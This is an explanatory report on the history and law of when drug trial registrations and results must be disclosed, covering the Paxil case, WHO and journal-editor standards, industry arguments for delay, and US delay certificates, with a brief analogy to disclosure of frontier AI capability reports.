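# Disputes over when drug trials must be disclosed, and what they suggest for frontier AI

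## What must be disclosed about a drug trial, and when?

A clinical trial is a study that assigns people to a medical treatment, or to a comparison such as a placebo (a dummy pill), and measures what happens to their health. Drug companies, universities and public agencies run trials to learn whether a treatment works and what harm it does. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rely on trials when deciding whether a company may sell a drug. Since the late 1990s, governments, medical journals and drug companies have argued over two duties, registration and results posting, and much of the dispute has been about timing. Registration means entering a trial's basic design in a public database at or near its start. Results posting means publishing the trial's summary results in that database, whether or not a journal article appears.

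Trials of a new drug come in phases. In phase 1, a small group, often of healthy volunteers, takes the drug so that researchers can see how the body handles it and which doses are toxic. In phase 2, patients take it so that researchers can look for first signs of benefit and settle the dose. In phase 3, researchers compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in larger groups, which provides most of the evidence for approval. Phase 4 trials follow approval. The whole process under FDA oversight takes ten years on average, according to the National Academies' *Current Registry Activities*, a chapter from a 2005 workshop on trial registries.

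A trial's sponsor is the company or institution that starts it and is responsible for it. Before the trial begins, the sponsor writes a protocol, which names a primary outcome, the measurement that will decide whether the treatment worked. Secondary outcomes carry less weight. The sponsor has to choose the primary outcome in advance because an ineffective drug can appear to work on some measures by chance. If a drug does nothing and researchers check seven independent measures, there is about a 30 per cent chance that at least one will pass the customary 5 per cent significance test. A sponsor that chose the primary outcome afterwards could pick whichever measure passed.

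### The paroxetine case

In June 2004 Eliot Spitzer, the attorney general of New York, sued GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), which sold the antidepressant paroxetine in the United States as Paxil. The FDA had approved it only for adults. American doctors may still prescribe an approved drug to other patients on their own judgement, and in 2002 they wrote about 2.1 million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents, according to the attorney general's *Complaint*. Those doctors depended on whatever trial evidence reached them.

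GSK had run three placebo-controlled trials in young people with depression. In Study 329, paroxetine did not beat placebo on either of its two primary outcomes, but it did on three of five secondary outcomes and on another measure added to the analysis later. Study 377 found no significant difference on any measure, and in Study 701 the placebo group did better on the primary outcome. When Spitzer sued, only Study 329 had appeared in a journal, in 2001. A 1998 GSK document quoted by the New York Attorney General gave the company's aim as managing the data to "minimise any potential negative commercial impact".

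The trials also raised a question of safety. In its reports, GSK classed suicidal thinking and acts, along with mood swings and crying, as "emotional lability". In Study 329 this affected 6.5 per cent of those on paroxetine (six young people), against 1.1 per cent on placebo. These numbers are too small to settle much. Across the three trials together, though, certain possibly suicide-related behaviours were about twice as frequent on paroxetine, which a doctor who had seen only one article could not have worked out.

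Regulators had the full results of GSK's paediatric Paxil (paroxetine) trials before the public did. GSK sent all three final reports to the FDA in 2002, with an application to approve the drug for a different childhood condition, and then to agencies abroad. In June 2003 the British regulator advised against paroxetine for depression in under-18s. Submitting results to an authority is separate from posting them publicly, and GSK posted the full results only on 10 June 2004, more than a year after submitting them and eight days after Spitzer sued.

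Spitzer's complaint is one side's account. GSK, which settled for $2.5 million, called the accusations "unfounded" and said it settled to avoid the cost of a defence, according to American Medical News' *Drug firm settles New York lawsuit over Paxil data* (2004). The FDA noted in 2003 that a trial which fails to show a benefit does not prove that there is none. But in 2015 independent researchers reanalysed Study 329, with access to the original case report forms for 34 per cent of its 275 participants. They moved some adverse events into more serious categories and found the drug neither effective nor safe, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data within the Context of the Trial Reporting System*. The 2001 article has not been retracted, though its journal attached an expression of concern in 2025. A judge has since dismissed a suit to force its retraction, according to Retraction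 Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*.

The August 2004 settlement contained an early disclosure timetable. Under the New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, GSK admitted no violation but agreed to post summaries of its studies. For drugs already on the market, it had ten months from a study's completion, or eight if it did not need to wait for a journal article. For new drugs, the ten months began when the drug was first marketed. GSK could also delay posting where it needed to secure intellectual property. The agreement allowed these delays even though the Los Angeles Times' *Glaxo to Disclose All Drug Studies* described GSK as the first major drug maker to promise disclosure of all its studies.

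GSK's conduct was an extreme form of a common practice. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members then represented 11 journals, described this practice in its September 2004 editorial *Clinical Trial Registration*. Researchers and editors are most interested in trials that show a large effect, less interested in negative trials and least interested in inconclusive ones, while trials that threaten somebody's finances are particularly likely to stay hidden. Doctors usually change their practice based on many studies, so missing trials bias the overall evidence. Krleža-Jerić (2005), in *Clinical Trial Registration*, pointed out that volunteers can be harmed too, because research teams who cannot see one another's trials repeat them and may expose participants to a substance whose harms another team has already found.

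### Four moments for disclosure

A public record made before the first participant joins fixes a trial's primary outcome while nobody knows the results, so readers can later compare what the sponsor planned to measure with what it reported. Under the current policy, in ICMJE's *L. Clinical Trials*, journals should consider a trial only if it was on a public registry at or before the first patient's consent. The editors add that registering a trial when submitting the manuscript serves none of the purposes of registration. The World Health Organization (WHO) holds that registering every interventional trial is a "scientific, ethical and moral responsibility", words that *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, repeats with approval.

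The editors' only sanction is refusal to publish. It can work even on a sponsor that is in no hurry to publish some of its trials, as with Studies 377 and 701, which had still not appeared in a journal when Spitzer sued. A company has to decide whether to register a trial before it knows whether the trial will succeed. To keep the chance of publishing a success, it has to register at the start, and then everyone can see that the trial took place. Registration doesn't reveal the results, though. If Studies 377 and 701 had been registered, doctors would have known to ask for the results, but the sponsor would have had to post them for doctors to see them in the registry.

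US law requires a sponsor to submit a trial's registration within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, according to *FDAAA 801 and the Final Rule*, the government's guide to the requirements. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) then generally has 30 days to post it, so the public may not see a trial until about seven weeks after it began. This deadline is looser than the editors' rule, though three weeks will rarely give a sponsor enough data to rewrite a primary outcome to fit the results. The US requirement also excludes phase 1 drug trials, which the editors' current definition includes.

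US law gives a drug trial's sponsor 12 months to post results after the primary completion date, the day researchers collect the final data for the primary outcome. The sponsor must report how many participants started and finished, their characteristics, the results for every primary and secondary outcome, and tables of adverse events, and must also post the protocol and statistical analysis plan. A sponsor who certifies that it is still seeking approval for the product can get up to two more years.

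Companies lose least by disclosing trial results once a drug is approved, because the drug is public by then. In January 2005 the industry's international associations offered to post the results of all but exploratory trials for any drug on sale in at least one country. According to the National Academies summary, they promised results for drugs that failed in development only if the results had significant medical importance, and then only "if possible". A failed drug never reaches approval, so if approval is the deadline, its results can stay private for good, even though other companies may be testing similar compounds on people.

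The table sets out the demands at each moment. EU law here means the Clinical Trials Regulation, which covers trials of medicines.

| Moment | Journal editors (ICMJE) | WHO | US law | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first participant | Public registration by first consent | Public registration | Protocol to the FDA for review before people receive a new drug; nothing public | Application through the EU database, and authorisation before the start |
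| Shortly after enrolment starts | Nothing further | Nothing further | Registration within 21 days | Notice of the start within 15 days |
| After the last data | Data sharing statement with the manuscript; no duty to post results | Key results within 12 months of primary completion | Results within 12 months of the primary completion date, or later with a delay certificate | Summary of results within 12 months of the trial's end |
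| At approval | Nothing further | Nothing further | Certified delay ends 30 days later; registrations of unapproved devices become public | Full clinical study report within 30 days |

A sponsor can obey the law and still not meet the journals' registration standard, set by the ICMJE. The ICMJE considers a registration inadequate if the public cannot read it, as with phase 1 trials in the EU database and trials of unapproved medical devices whose US entries remain unpublished until approval. US law provides for fines and the loss of federal grants, while the WHO has no sanctions.

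### How the rules came about

Congress acted first, ordering a public registry in the FDA Modernization Act of 1997. Since February 2000, sponsors testing drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions have had to enter their trials in ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine runs. The registry was meant to help patients, doctors and researchers find trials. Its required fields left out the primary outcome, it had no provision for results, and nobody could make sponsors comply.

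The editors' policy applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005 and gave older trials until 13 September of that year to register. *Clinical trial registration: looking back and moving ahead*, the editors' follow-up, reports that ClinicalTrials.gov held 13,153 trials before the policy and 22,714 a month after it took effect. The threat from a handful of journals led to more than 9,000 new entries two years before Congress widened the legal duty to register.

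The WHO took up the subject in the same period. *Registering transparency*, a history of its work from 2004 to 2006, attributes its involvement to the Paxil litigation and the editors' statement. A WHO consultation in April 2005 agreed on 20 items that every registration should contain (there are now 24), and the organisation built a platform to link national registries through a common standard.

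The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 extended registration to most drug and device trials beyond the earliest stage. It also required sponsors to submit results for the first time, though only for products already approved for some use. A 2016 rule, in force from January 2017, removed that limit and clarified terms that had left sponsors unsure of their duties. For example, the Act covered "controlled" trials, but it was unclear whether these included trials with a single group of patients. *Trial Reporting in ClinicalTrials.gov* (Zarin, Tse and colleagues, 2016) explains that the rule includes them if the sponsor specified an outcome in advance. NIH must also post an entry within 30 days even if its quality checks have found faults, so a sponsor can no longer delay publication by submitting a poor record.

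The European Union adopted its regulation in 2014 and applied it from January 2022. The regulation initially allowed publication of some trial documents to be postponed for up to seven years after the trial ended. The journal editors have since moved their registration deadline from the start of enrolment, set in 2004, to the first patient's consent. ICMJE (2026) revised its registration guidance in January, and The Publication Plan's *ICMJE Recommendations 2026 update* (2026) describes the revision as a change of timing.

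### Patients, researchers and rivals

A registry entry for a phase 2 trial might give the compound, the disease, the primary outcome and the expected completion date. Patients can use this information to decide whether to volunteer. Researchers can check whether somebody is already studying the question and, later, whether the published outcome matches the planned one. A public registry can't give patients and researchers this information without also showing competitors which disease the sponsor is pursuing, which compound it is testing and roughly when it expects results.

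Companies objected early that disclosure could cause competitive harm, meaning a loss to the disclosing firm because rivals learn something they can use. In 2005 they asked to withhold five of the WHO's 20 items from immediate publication, and Ronald Krall and Frank Rockhold of GSK warned that disclosure in too much detail could "jeopardize the competitive investment" behind new medicines, as Krleža-Jerić reported. The ICMJE editors had already addressed this argument in their 2004 statement. They did not deny that rivals might gain, but replied that greater public confidence in research would make up for the harm. The statement did not estimate the size of either the harm or the benefit. If the harm is real but fades with time, a delay in disclosure might satisfy everyone, leaving the questions of how long the delay should be and who decides.

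The same problem now arises in artificial intelligence. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, though each law that regulates such companies defines them differently. Developers test their models' abilities, including dangerous ones such as carrying out cyberattacks, and a capability report describes those abilities and how the developer or others tested them. Governments, users and outside researchers have reason to want the report early, much as doctors wanted the paroxetine results, but competitors can study it for signs of how far ahead the developer is and how it got there. Choosing a trigger, the event that starts a disclosure deadline, is harder for AI models than for drug trials. A drug trial has a first participant, a last measurement and, if all goes well, an approval date. Training an AI model involves no trial participants, and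 in most countries the developer needs no approval to release it, so lawmakers must pick some other event, such as the end of training, the first use inside the company or the public release.

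## Why did companies want to withhold five registration items?

Companies objected to what registration would reveal at the start of a trial, and their objections became more specific as the proposals did. In January 2005, four trade associations representing drug companies in Europe, Japan, the United States and worldwide published the *Joint Position on the Disclosure of Clinical Trial Information* (EFPIA, IFPMA, JPMA and PhRMA, 2005). They promised that companies would enter their trials in a free public registry within 21 days of the first enrolment. They excluded exploratory trials, which produce hypotheses for later trials to test. These included phase 1 trials and some phase 2 trials.

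The associations designed the entry for patients looking for a trial to join. It would give a brief title, a description in lay terms, the disease, the phase, who could take part, where, and whom to contact. It had to give only the type of treatment, such as "drug" or "vaccine", and did not have to include the outcomes or the number of participants. A sponsor could have kept this promise without disclosing which compound it was testing or how it would judge success.

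### The WHO's 20 items

The WHO's April 2005 consultation, which included drug companies, journal editors and the two main registries, went further with its list of 20 items. Krleža-Jerić, who worked at Canada's federal health research agency, divided the items into administrative facts and descriptions of the trial itself. The table uses her division.

| Kind of item | Items on the April 2005 list |
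|---|---|
| Identification and administration | Unique trial number; registration date; secondary identification numbers; funding sources; primary sponsor; secondary sponsors; public contact; scientific contact; research ethics review; expected start date |
| Description, not in dispute | Brief title; condition; key inclusion and exclusion criteria; study type; recruitment status |
| Description, in dispute | Official scientific title; interventions; target sample size; primary outcome; key secondary outcomes |

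The WHO later replaced the ethics review item with the countries of recruitment and kept the five disputed items.

A sponsor that wanted to hide its drug or its outcome had to hide the trial's scientific title too. The journal editors adopted the WHO's list in May 2005, and *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) explained that the title must name the treatment, the condition and the outcome. Its model was "The International Study of Digoxin and Death from Congestive Heart Failure". Sponsors also calculate the sample size from the size of effect they hope to detect, so a rival's statistician can partly infer that effect size from it.

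Under "intervention", the list already let a sponsor enter a company serial number instead of a name if the drug was not yet on sale anywhere. These codes hid less than they might seem to, because some patients discussed and sought out experimental drugs by code. Cancer World's *A trial of strength* (2006) described a German leukaemia patient, Jan, who used online patient groups to weigh his options and joined an early trial of a drug then known only as STI-571, later sold as Glivec. On another patient-run site, people were discussing a Bristol-Myers Squibb compound by its code number while the company was still testing it.

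Industry representatives at the April meeting already believed that the five items were often commercially sensitive, and they proposed to publish them late or never for some trials. In its record of the meeting, the WHO accepted that a sponsor might see one or more of the items as sensitive and want to delay their release. In September 2005 the four associations broadly adopted the WHO's list, but they argued that sponsors should be able to withhold the five items until the drug was approved. *Clinical Trials Registration* (Rockhold and Krall, 2006), a letter from two GSK executives, presented this position as support for what the WHO meeting had agreed. The position was a real shift from January, when the associations had not offered to make the five items public at all, but it still meant that the public might never see them for a drug that failed.

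### The case for delay

The National Academies' *Content of a Clinical Trial Registry* records the most concrete account of the harm from early disclosure, which Alan Breier, chief medical officer of Eli Lilly, gave at a workshop in June 2005. He described a drug acting on oestrogen receptors that had entered a six-year phase 3 programme costing more than $100 million. The company could have designed the trials in several ways and aimed at several diseases. Breier said that if it posted its full plan at the outset, others could copy it and perhaps reach the market first, while patients would gain nothing because no doctor could prescribe the drug for six years.

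Jeffrey Drazen, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, replied that a competitor who copies a trial will always be behind. Whether he is right depends on the drug. To overtake the leader, the rival Breier describes must already own a similar compound that is ready for large trials, and must then recruit patients faster. Such a rival may well exist if several companies are developing the same class of drug, and it would learn a good deal from the leader's choice of disease and outcome. Drazen is probably right if the drug is the first in its class.

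The Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO), the US trade body for biotechnology companies, raised the same concern with the WHO in a letter of 30 September 2005. BIO (2005) wrote that the five items could signal what a sponsor was targeting and so put "an entire research program at risk of being unfairly copied by others". It added that more than 85 per cent of its members had fewer than 100 employees, that their products took 15 years on average to develop, and that early-stage firms typically lived on venture capital. Investors fund such firms for years before they sell anything, so a greater risk of copying should make them invest less. BIO said only that disclosure would reduce the incentive to invest, without estimating by how much.

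The National Academies recorded a related worry about disclosing a trial's expected completion date, which was not among the WHO's 20 items. Analysts follow a listed company's trials closely, and a missed date can lower its share price. A small company with only one or two compounds would suffer most.

BIO's other argument was that registration could prevent companies from getting patents. Patent law protects only what is new, and anything already public when a company applies counts as prior art, which can defeat the application. BIO warned that a registry entry for a new use, formulation or dosing regime might count as prior art, leaving the company unable to patent it after a successful trial. Courts have since had to decide whether such entries count.

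A company can avoid this by applying for a patent before it registers the trial, but patents run for a fixed term from the application. As Guy Willis of IFPMA, the international federation, told Humphreys in *Clinical trials initiative*, "The later you patent, the later your patent expires." For a new compound, then, the company would lose some months or years of protected sales. A new dose or use is a harder case, since a company may not know that it has anything worth patenting until the trial ends.

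Companies also argued that sponsors would register fewer trials under strict rules. Frank Rockhold of GSK told the workshop that if the aim was to register as many trials as possible, nobody should get "hung up on the few trials" whose details had to stay masked until they finished. Marjorie Speers, who ran an organisation that accredits programmes for protecting research participants, said a voluntary scheme would have to accept that some information was proprietary. No law required registration for most trials at the time, so a sponsor that had to disclose every item or none could leave the trial out.

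The editors had weakened that argument by making publication depend on registration, but they also partly accepted it. Their May 2005 statement acknowledged that compulsory registration could hold back innovation when a trial was meant only to explore how a disease works or to guide later studies. For two years, each editor would decide case by case whether to consider an unregistered trial of this kind, and its authors would have to justify not registering it.

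Companies said they would rarely need the delay. Annetta Beauregard of Eli Lilly told the workshop that in most cases every field would be online before the first patient enrolled. In April 2006 PhRMA, the US drug industry association, told the WHO that there might be "infrequent instances" when a company wished to withhold an item, according to MDedge's *WHO Moves to Standardize Clinical Trial Info*. If the instances were that rare, a rule that allowed no delay would have done companies little harm outside a few trials, though the harm in those few might have been large.

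James Mullen, who headed the biotechnology company Biogen Idec and chaired BIO's board, told the workshop's organisers that disclosing trials of unapproved products would publicise companies' know-how and strategies. Alfred Sandrock, who led neurology research at the same company, took the opposite view, saying there were "precious few secrets in this business". He suggested that a sponsor with a novel way of measuring a disease could register what it was measuring but not how. An entry might list the 12-month change in brain atrophy, as measured by magnetic resonance imaging, and leave out the scanner settings and the analysis. A rival could not repeat the measurement from that entry, but a doctor or editor would still know what the trial was about.

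### Escrow

As a compromise, companies suggested escrow, in which a sponsor deposits information with a trusted body that withholds it from the public for a time. In January 2005 the four associations had offered to explore placing extra protocol details in a "secure, non-public" electronic repository, which would release them to journals when a sponsor sought publication. They pointed to EudraCT, the European database of medicine trials. Regulators could read it from the start, but the public would see only part of it, after approval. BIO thought a "blinded repository" was worth exploring. Drazen, who had heard the idea in talks with commercial sponsors, called it a lockbox.

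Such a scheme would have worked roughly as follows. The sponsor files all 20 items before enrolment, and the registry publishes 15 and seals the other five. When the sponsor submits a paper, the journal's editor opens the sealed items and checks whether the paper's primary outcome is the one the sponsor first chose. The sealed items become public once the drug wins approval.

This would catch a sponsor that changed its outcome before publishing, but it would not help with trials that were never published. Deborah Zarin, the director of ClinicalTrials.gov, gave the workshop an example from the paroxetine affair. If suicidality had only ever been a secondary outcome in trials of the drug, neither a reviewer assessing the risk nor a parent deciding whether to enrol a child would know how many trials had looked at it. Harold Sox, who edited *Annals of Internal Medicine*, thought six years was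 too long to conceal a field, because people who summarise the evidence need to judge how unfinished trials might change it.

Patient representatives at the workshop were less hostile to escrow than the editors were. Most accepted limited withholding of information for the sake of new treatments. Sharon Terry of the Genetic Alliance, a patient group, would accept a lockbox if a great deal of information stayed outside it and everything was eventually disclosed. Myrl Weinberg of the National Health Council disliked the word "lockbox" and wanted to know exactly what sponsors would withhold and until when.

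Krleža-Jerić asked who would approve the reason for withholding an item and who would decide when to release it. Nobody had settled either point. If sponsors decided for themselves, they could call any trial sensitive, and no outsider could check the claim without reading the withheld items. The companies said delays would be rare, but that depended on their own judgement of each case.

Krleža-Jerić also tested the scheme on an imaginary breast cancer trial by writing its registry entry without the five disputed items. Of the 15 items left, only five described the trial: a brief title, the condition, the key criteria for taking part, the study type and the recruitment status. A reader could learn that somebody was running a breast cancer trial and what kind of patient it accepted, but not which treatment it tested, what the researchers would measure or how many people they needed. Companies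 had said that the 15 items were enough for recruiting participants. She allowed that they might seem so, but argued that they did not meet scientific and ethical needs.

Much of the dispute was about what a registry was for. BIO argued that when a trial begins, the disputed details are "surely not helpful to anyone other than a competitor", since patients learn them when they give informed consent. That is a fair point about recruitment, but it leaves out the registry's other purpose, which is to make companies commit publicly to a primary outcome before anyone knows the results.

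Informed consent also weakened the claim that the details were secret. Sponsors bound the doctors on a trial by confidentiality agreements, but Patty Delaney, who worked on cancer at the FDA and had taken part in a trial herself, told the workshop that patients were free to tell anyone. She would have gone straight to a myeloma group's website. A rival seeking a particular trial's details could look there too, but a doctor or reviewer without time to search would have only the registry entry.

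### What companies wrote in the registry

Companies were already registering trials while the dispute continued. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, compared the registry's contents on 20 May and 11 October of that year, before and after the journal editors' 13 September deadline for registering older trials. They checked whether entries for drug and vaccine trials gave the intervention's real name or serial number, or only a phrase such as "investigational drug". US law made this field compulsory for the trials it covered. They also counted how many of the 2,670 trials that companies registered between the two dates gave a primary outcome, which was optional for companies, although the editors asked for it.

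| Company | Drug trials with a vague drug name, 20 May | Drug trials with a vague drug name, 11 October | New records giving a primary outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | 120 of 132 | 1 of 184 | 9 of 46 (20%) |
| GSK | 53 of 104 | 48 of 232 | 63 of 66 (95%) |
| Pfizer | 22 of 75 | 32 of 299 | 221 of 224 (99%) |
| Lilly | 3 of 96 | 3 of 232 | 121 of 136 (89%) |
| Novartis | None | None | 8 of 239 (3%) |

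All the vague drug names came from four companies. The other 571 companies in the registry in October gave a name or serial number every time. Merck had hidden the drug's identity in 91 per cent of its records in May. By October it had added drug names to 94 of those records and serial numbers to 25, leaving one still vague. GSK corrected only six of its 53 vague entries. Pfizer corrected four of 22 but added 14 new ones, so it had more vague entries than before, although they made up a smaller share of its records.

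In May, Merck had technically complied with the law by filling in the field. The law did not specify how informative an entry had to be, which limited what the registry's staff could enforce, but the editors could demand more. Their May statement, which drew on an early search by Zarin, called "investigational drug" a meaningless phrase and warned that uninformative terms would make a registration inadequate. Merck risked losing publication in leading journals, and it named the drug in all 52 of its new drug trials.

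Comparing two dates cannot prove that the editors caused the change. The WHO was also pressing for disclosure that summer, and members of Congress had introduced bills on registration. But new registrations clustered around the editors' deadline of 13 September. Among the trials that companies registered between the two dates, 45 per cent fell outside the FDA's investigational-drug system, compared with 4 per cent of those on the registry in May. The 1997 law did not require companies to register such trials, so fear of that law can't explain why they did.

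The result was weaker for primary outcomes. Companies left the field blank in 24 per cent of the new records. Zarin and her colleagues graded 657 entries from the ten largest companies and found 17 per cent vague, for example "clinical response" or "tolerability". Only 31 per cent gave both a specific measure and when researchers would take it, as in "mortality from any cause at 30 days". A sponsor that enters only "clinical response" can choose the specific measure afterwards.

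Pfizer and GSK published a primary outcome for nearly every new trial despite the claimed competitive harm, while Novartis almost never did. Merck came to name nearly all its drugs but withheld most of its outcomes, while Pfizer gave nearly all its outcomes but did not name the drug in 11 per cent of its records. Companies may have had different things to protect, but differences this wide suggest that habit and policy mattered as much as the risk in any one trial. Daniel Vasella, who was Novartis's chief executive and chaired IFPMA, said in September 2005 that the federation's new trial portal showed a "commitment to full transparency". Roche told Cancer World that it had always named its drugs and would supply all 20 items by March 2006, but in the 2005 data it had given a primary outcome in none of 13 new records.

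Zarin and her colleagues probably undercounted the evasion. Their search caught phrases such as "investigational drug" but would have missed "tyrosine kinase inhibitor", which names a large family of cancer drugs. One person graded the outcome entries.

A wider survey found worse compliance, with the blame spread more evenly. In *Compliance of clinical trial registries*, Moja, Moschetti and colleagues (2009) sampled 610 records between April and August 2005 from 21 registries run by governments, companies, charities and hospitals. Only 29.7 per cent of the records gave all five items the researchers checked: the condition, the treatment, the study type, at least one outcome and the criteria for taking part. They used a stricter test than Zarin's team, counting an entry like "adjuvant treatment" as missing.

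| Disputed item | Records that gave it |
|---|---|
| Scientific title | 89.3% |
| Interventions | 58.4% |
| Target sample size | 55.2% |
| Primary outcome | 40.5% |
| Key secondary outcomes | 21.6% |

Commercial secrecy can't account for most of these gaps. In the sample from local registries, which hospitals and clinical research centres ran, only 2.2 per cent of records gave a primary outcome, and the companies' own registries did better on trial design than the others. Moja and colleagues suggested that company registries mainly listed approved drugs, whose details were no longer sensitive. Some registries never asked for the missing items, so sponsors had no field in which to enter them. This was easier to fix. Of the 11 registries that published instructions, six had added items by February 2007, raising their average from 10 to 16 of the WHO's 20. By then ClinicalTrials.gov, the international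 ISRCTN register and the Australian registry asked for all 20. The researchers did not sample the records again, so we can't tell from their study whether sponsors filled in the new fields.

### The WHO's decision

By early 2006 the WHO accepted that academic and commercial concerns might justify some delay. It said the open issue was "the timing of disclosure, not whether to disclose". According to Cancer World, the WHO seemed ready to allow a delay of six months or a year for some items. It also asked on its website for precise examples of how disclosure could damage commercial confidentiality or intellectual property rights.

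The WHO held a last consultation on 26 April with industry, patients, governments, editors, ethics committees and academics. On 19 May 2006 it announced that there would be no delay for any of the 20 items, as Fleck reported in *No delayed disclosure for registration of clinical trials*. It said sponsors should register every trial before enrolling anyone and immediately disclose the whole record, including for early trials in healthy volunteers. This went well beyond the journal editors' requirements at the time, which exempted phase 1 trials. David Korn of the Association of American Medical Colleges told Humphreys that the inclusion of early trials was "frankly unexpected".

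Ida Sim, who coordinated the WHO project, and four colleagues explained the decision in *The Lancet*, as quoted in *WHO Calls for Transparency in Clinical Research* (2006). They found the arguments for delay "neither convincing nor compelling". They wrote that companies differed so much in what they disclosed that it was hard to tell which disclosures truly threatened anyone. They added that much of the supposedly sensitive information was already sold by commercial intelligence services or available from participants and consumer websites. They also saw no convincing evidence that disclosure harmed competition and thus innovation.

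Davina Ghersi, a research fellow at the University of Sydney, told Humphreys that none of the parties who objected during the consultation could give a concrete example of full disclosure at registration harming a trial or its sponsor. When Humphreys asked Willis of IFPMA about the WHO team's conclusion, he answered, "That's one point of view." Andrew Freeman of GSK was more specific, saying that early disclosure of drug names and outcomes could "in rare circumstances" prevent a patent or reveal new ways of assessing a drug, though he named no case.

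The lack of examples of competitive harm weakens the companies' case, though less than the WHO's team supposed. Full disclosure at registration was new in 2005, and the sponsors most afraid of it had been leaving fields vague or empty. A company that loses ground to a rival may also be unable to prove that the rival learned anything from a registry. Still, the associations had claimed that the five items were often sensitive, and hundreds of companies had been naming their drugs on ClinicalTrials.gov. If the harm had been common, someone should have been able to give the WHO an example when it asked.

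WHO officials also responded to sponsors who feared falling behind, telling Psychiatric News that nobody would gain an advantage if everyone disclosed the same 20 items (*International Push Under Way To Improve Drug-Trials Data*, 2006). But the WHO's standard was voluntary, and a company that complied while its rivals did not would reveal its plans without seeing theirs. Even with full compliance, a company with an original idea would have more to lose than one looking for something to copy. Equal disclosure also doesn't answer the patent argument, because an entry that counts as prior art works against the company that wrote it, whatever its rivals do.

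Iain Chalmers, who sat on the WHO's advisory board, said before the decision that the organisation lacked "the muscle" and that change would depend on journals and research ethics committees. Journals already required the same 20 items for trials beyond phase 1, but the WHO could rely only on persuasion for phase 1 trials.

IFPMA rejected the WHO's decision. Its director, Harvey Bale, said the decision reflected the views of some of those consulted and was "not a consensus". Individual companies were quicker to accept disclosure than their federation. According to Krleža-Jerić's *Author's Reply* (2006) to a letter from Rockhold and Krall, GSK intended to disclose at least the 20 items and saw no need for escrow. After the WHO's decision, GSK said it would also register its phase 1 trials in healthy volunteers.

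Researchers outside the companies were also divided. *Do trialists endorse clinical trial registration?* surveyed people who run trials about delaying disclosure of the five items when a sponsor might consider them sensitive. Fifty-three per cent opposed any delay and 31 per cent supported one. Most of those who accepted a delay wanted it to end when the trial finished or regulators approved the product.

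The associations revised their joint position in November 2009. Members would now disclose information on all trials in patients, including early safety trials of medicines for life-threatening conditions, according to The Pharma Letter's *New joint industry transparency position requires companies to disclose all clinical trials* (2009). The commitment still excluded trials in healthy volunteers. EFPIA's *Joint Position on the Disclosure of Clinical Trial Information* (2009) kept the 2005 reservation for intellectual property and added that disclosure must conform to "current national practices in patent law".

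## Which delays does US law allow, and how do they work?

Sixteen months after the WHO refused to let companies delay disclosure at registration, Congress passed a law that allows several delays. omb.report's *Certification to Accompany Drug, Biological Product, and Device Applications or Submissions* (2007) reproduces the relevant part of that law, the FDA Amendments Act, including its deadlines and exceptions. On drug registration, Congress largely sided with the WHO. Sponsors must submit the drug's name, the target sample size and the primary and secondary outcomes, and NIH must post them within 30 days. The remaining disputed item, the official scientific title, became compulsory for trials that began on or after 18 January 2017. The law allows drug companies delays at the results stage, and allows makers of medical devices one at registration as well.

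Congress left the Department of Health and Human Services, which contains both NIH and the FDA, to decide whether sponsors should submit results for products that the FDA had never approved, and whether to extend the results deadline from one year to as much as 18 months. Congress gave the department three years to write the regulation, but it took nine. The department published a proposal in November 2014 and the final version, the National Institutes of Health's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), in September 2016. The rule's preamble answers objections from companies and others. The current text is in the government's online edition of its regulations, eCFR's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016).

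### The ordinary deadlines

The sponsor must register a trial within 21 calendar days of the first participant's enrolment. People count as enrolled once they have completed the informed consent process and agreed to take part, so those who are screened and turned away generally do not count. The sponsor may make the trial's lead investigator responsible for registering the trial and submitting its results, if the investigator controls the data and has the right to publish.

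The one-year deadline for reporting results runs from the primary completion date. If a trial has several primary outcomes, that is the date when researchers finish collecting data for all of them. Trials that stop early also have a primary completion date, so a sponsor cannot avoid reporting by ending a trial that is going badly. The Act had counted the year from the estimated or actual completion date, whichever came first, so if a trial overran by more than a year, its results would have been due before they existed. The rule counts from the actual date.

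Researchers often keep collecting other data after that date. A cancer trial might measure tumour growth after one year as its primary outcome and survival after five years as a secondary one. The sponsor submits the tumour results by the ordinary deadline and the survival results within a year of the last survival measurement. The same rule applies to late data on adverse events. The department preferred these instalments to an 18-month deadline for every trial, because the main results would still arrive within a year.

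### The certificate for a product not yet approved

A sponsor can postpone submitting results by filing a delay certificate before the one-year deadline. For a new product, the sponsor certifies that the FDA had not approved the product for any use before the primary completion date, that the sponsor intends to continue development, and that it is seeking approval or may do so in future. The word "may" makes this test easy to meet. The Department of Health and Human Services chose it because a company that has just finished a phase 2 trial may know only that it plans another trial. The sponsor does not have to attach evidence, though false statements can bring penalties.

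The delay ends 30 days after the FDA approves the product for any use that the trial studied. It also ends if the sponsor withdraws its application for approval and does not resubmit it within 210 days, in which case the results are due 30 days later. It does not end if the FDA refuses approval. Under the regulation's wording, it also continues if the sponsor quietly drops the drug before applying, because there is no application to withdraw. The department wrote in the preamble that a sponsor in that position should submit its results as soon as practicable, though in practice only the sponsor knows when it dropped the drug.

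Results are due no later than two years after the sponsor files the certificate. A sponsor that files just before the one-year deadline therefore gets almost three years from the primary completion date. Each trial can have only one certificate. The public record shows that the sponsor has delayed its results but doesn't give the reason.

A certificate leaves the results with the sponsor, unlike the escrow that companies suggested in 2005. The FDA will receive the results if the sponsor applies for approval, but during the delay NIH cannot check whether they are complete or exist in a usable form.

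The two-year limit for new products comes from the department's rule. Under the Act alone, a sponsor had to submit results within 30 days after a product's first approval, however long approval took, and did not have to submit results for a product that was never approved. The drug industry's associations had offered much the same in 2005. The Act contained a two-year limit for new uses of approved products, which the department copied for new products.

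### The certificate for a new use

Companies often test a drug that is already on sale against a different disease. The results could affect patients at once, because doctors may already be prescribing the drug for that disease, as they did with paroxetine for children. Congress set a stricter test for delaying these results. The trial's sponsor must be the drug's manufacturer and must either have applied for approval of the new use or certify that it will do so within one year. A university that tests a company's drug on its own initiative can't delay its results this way.

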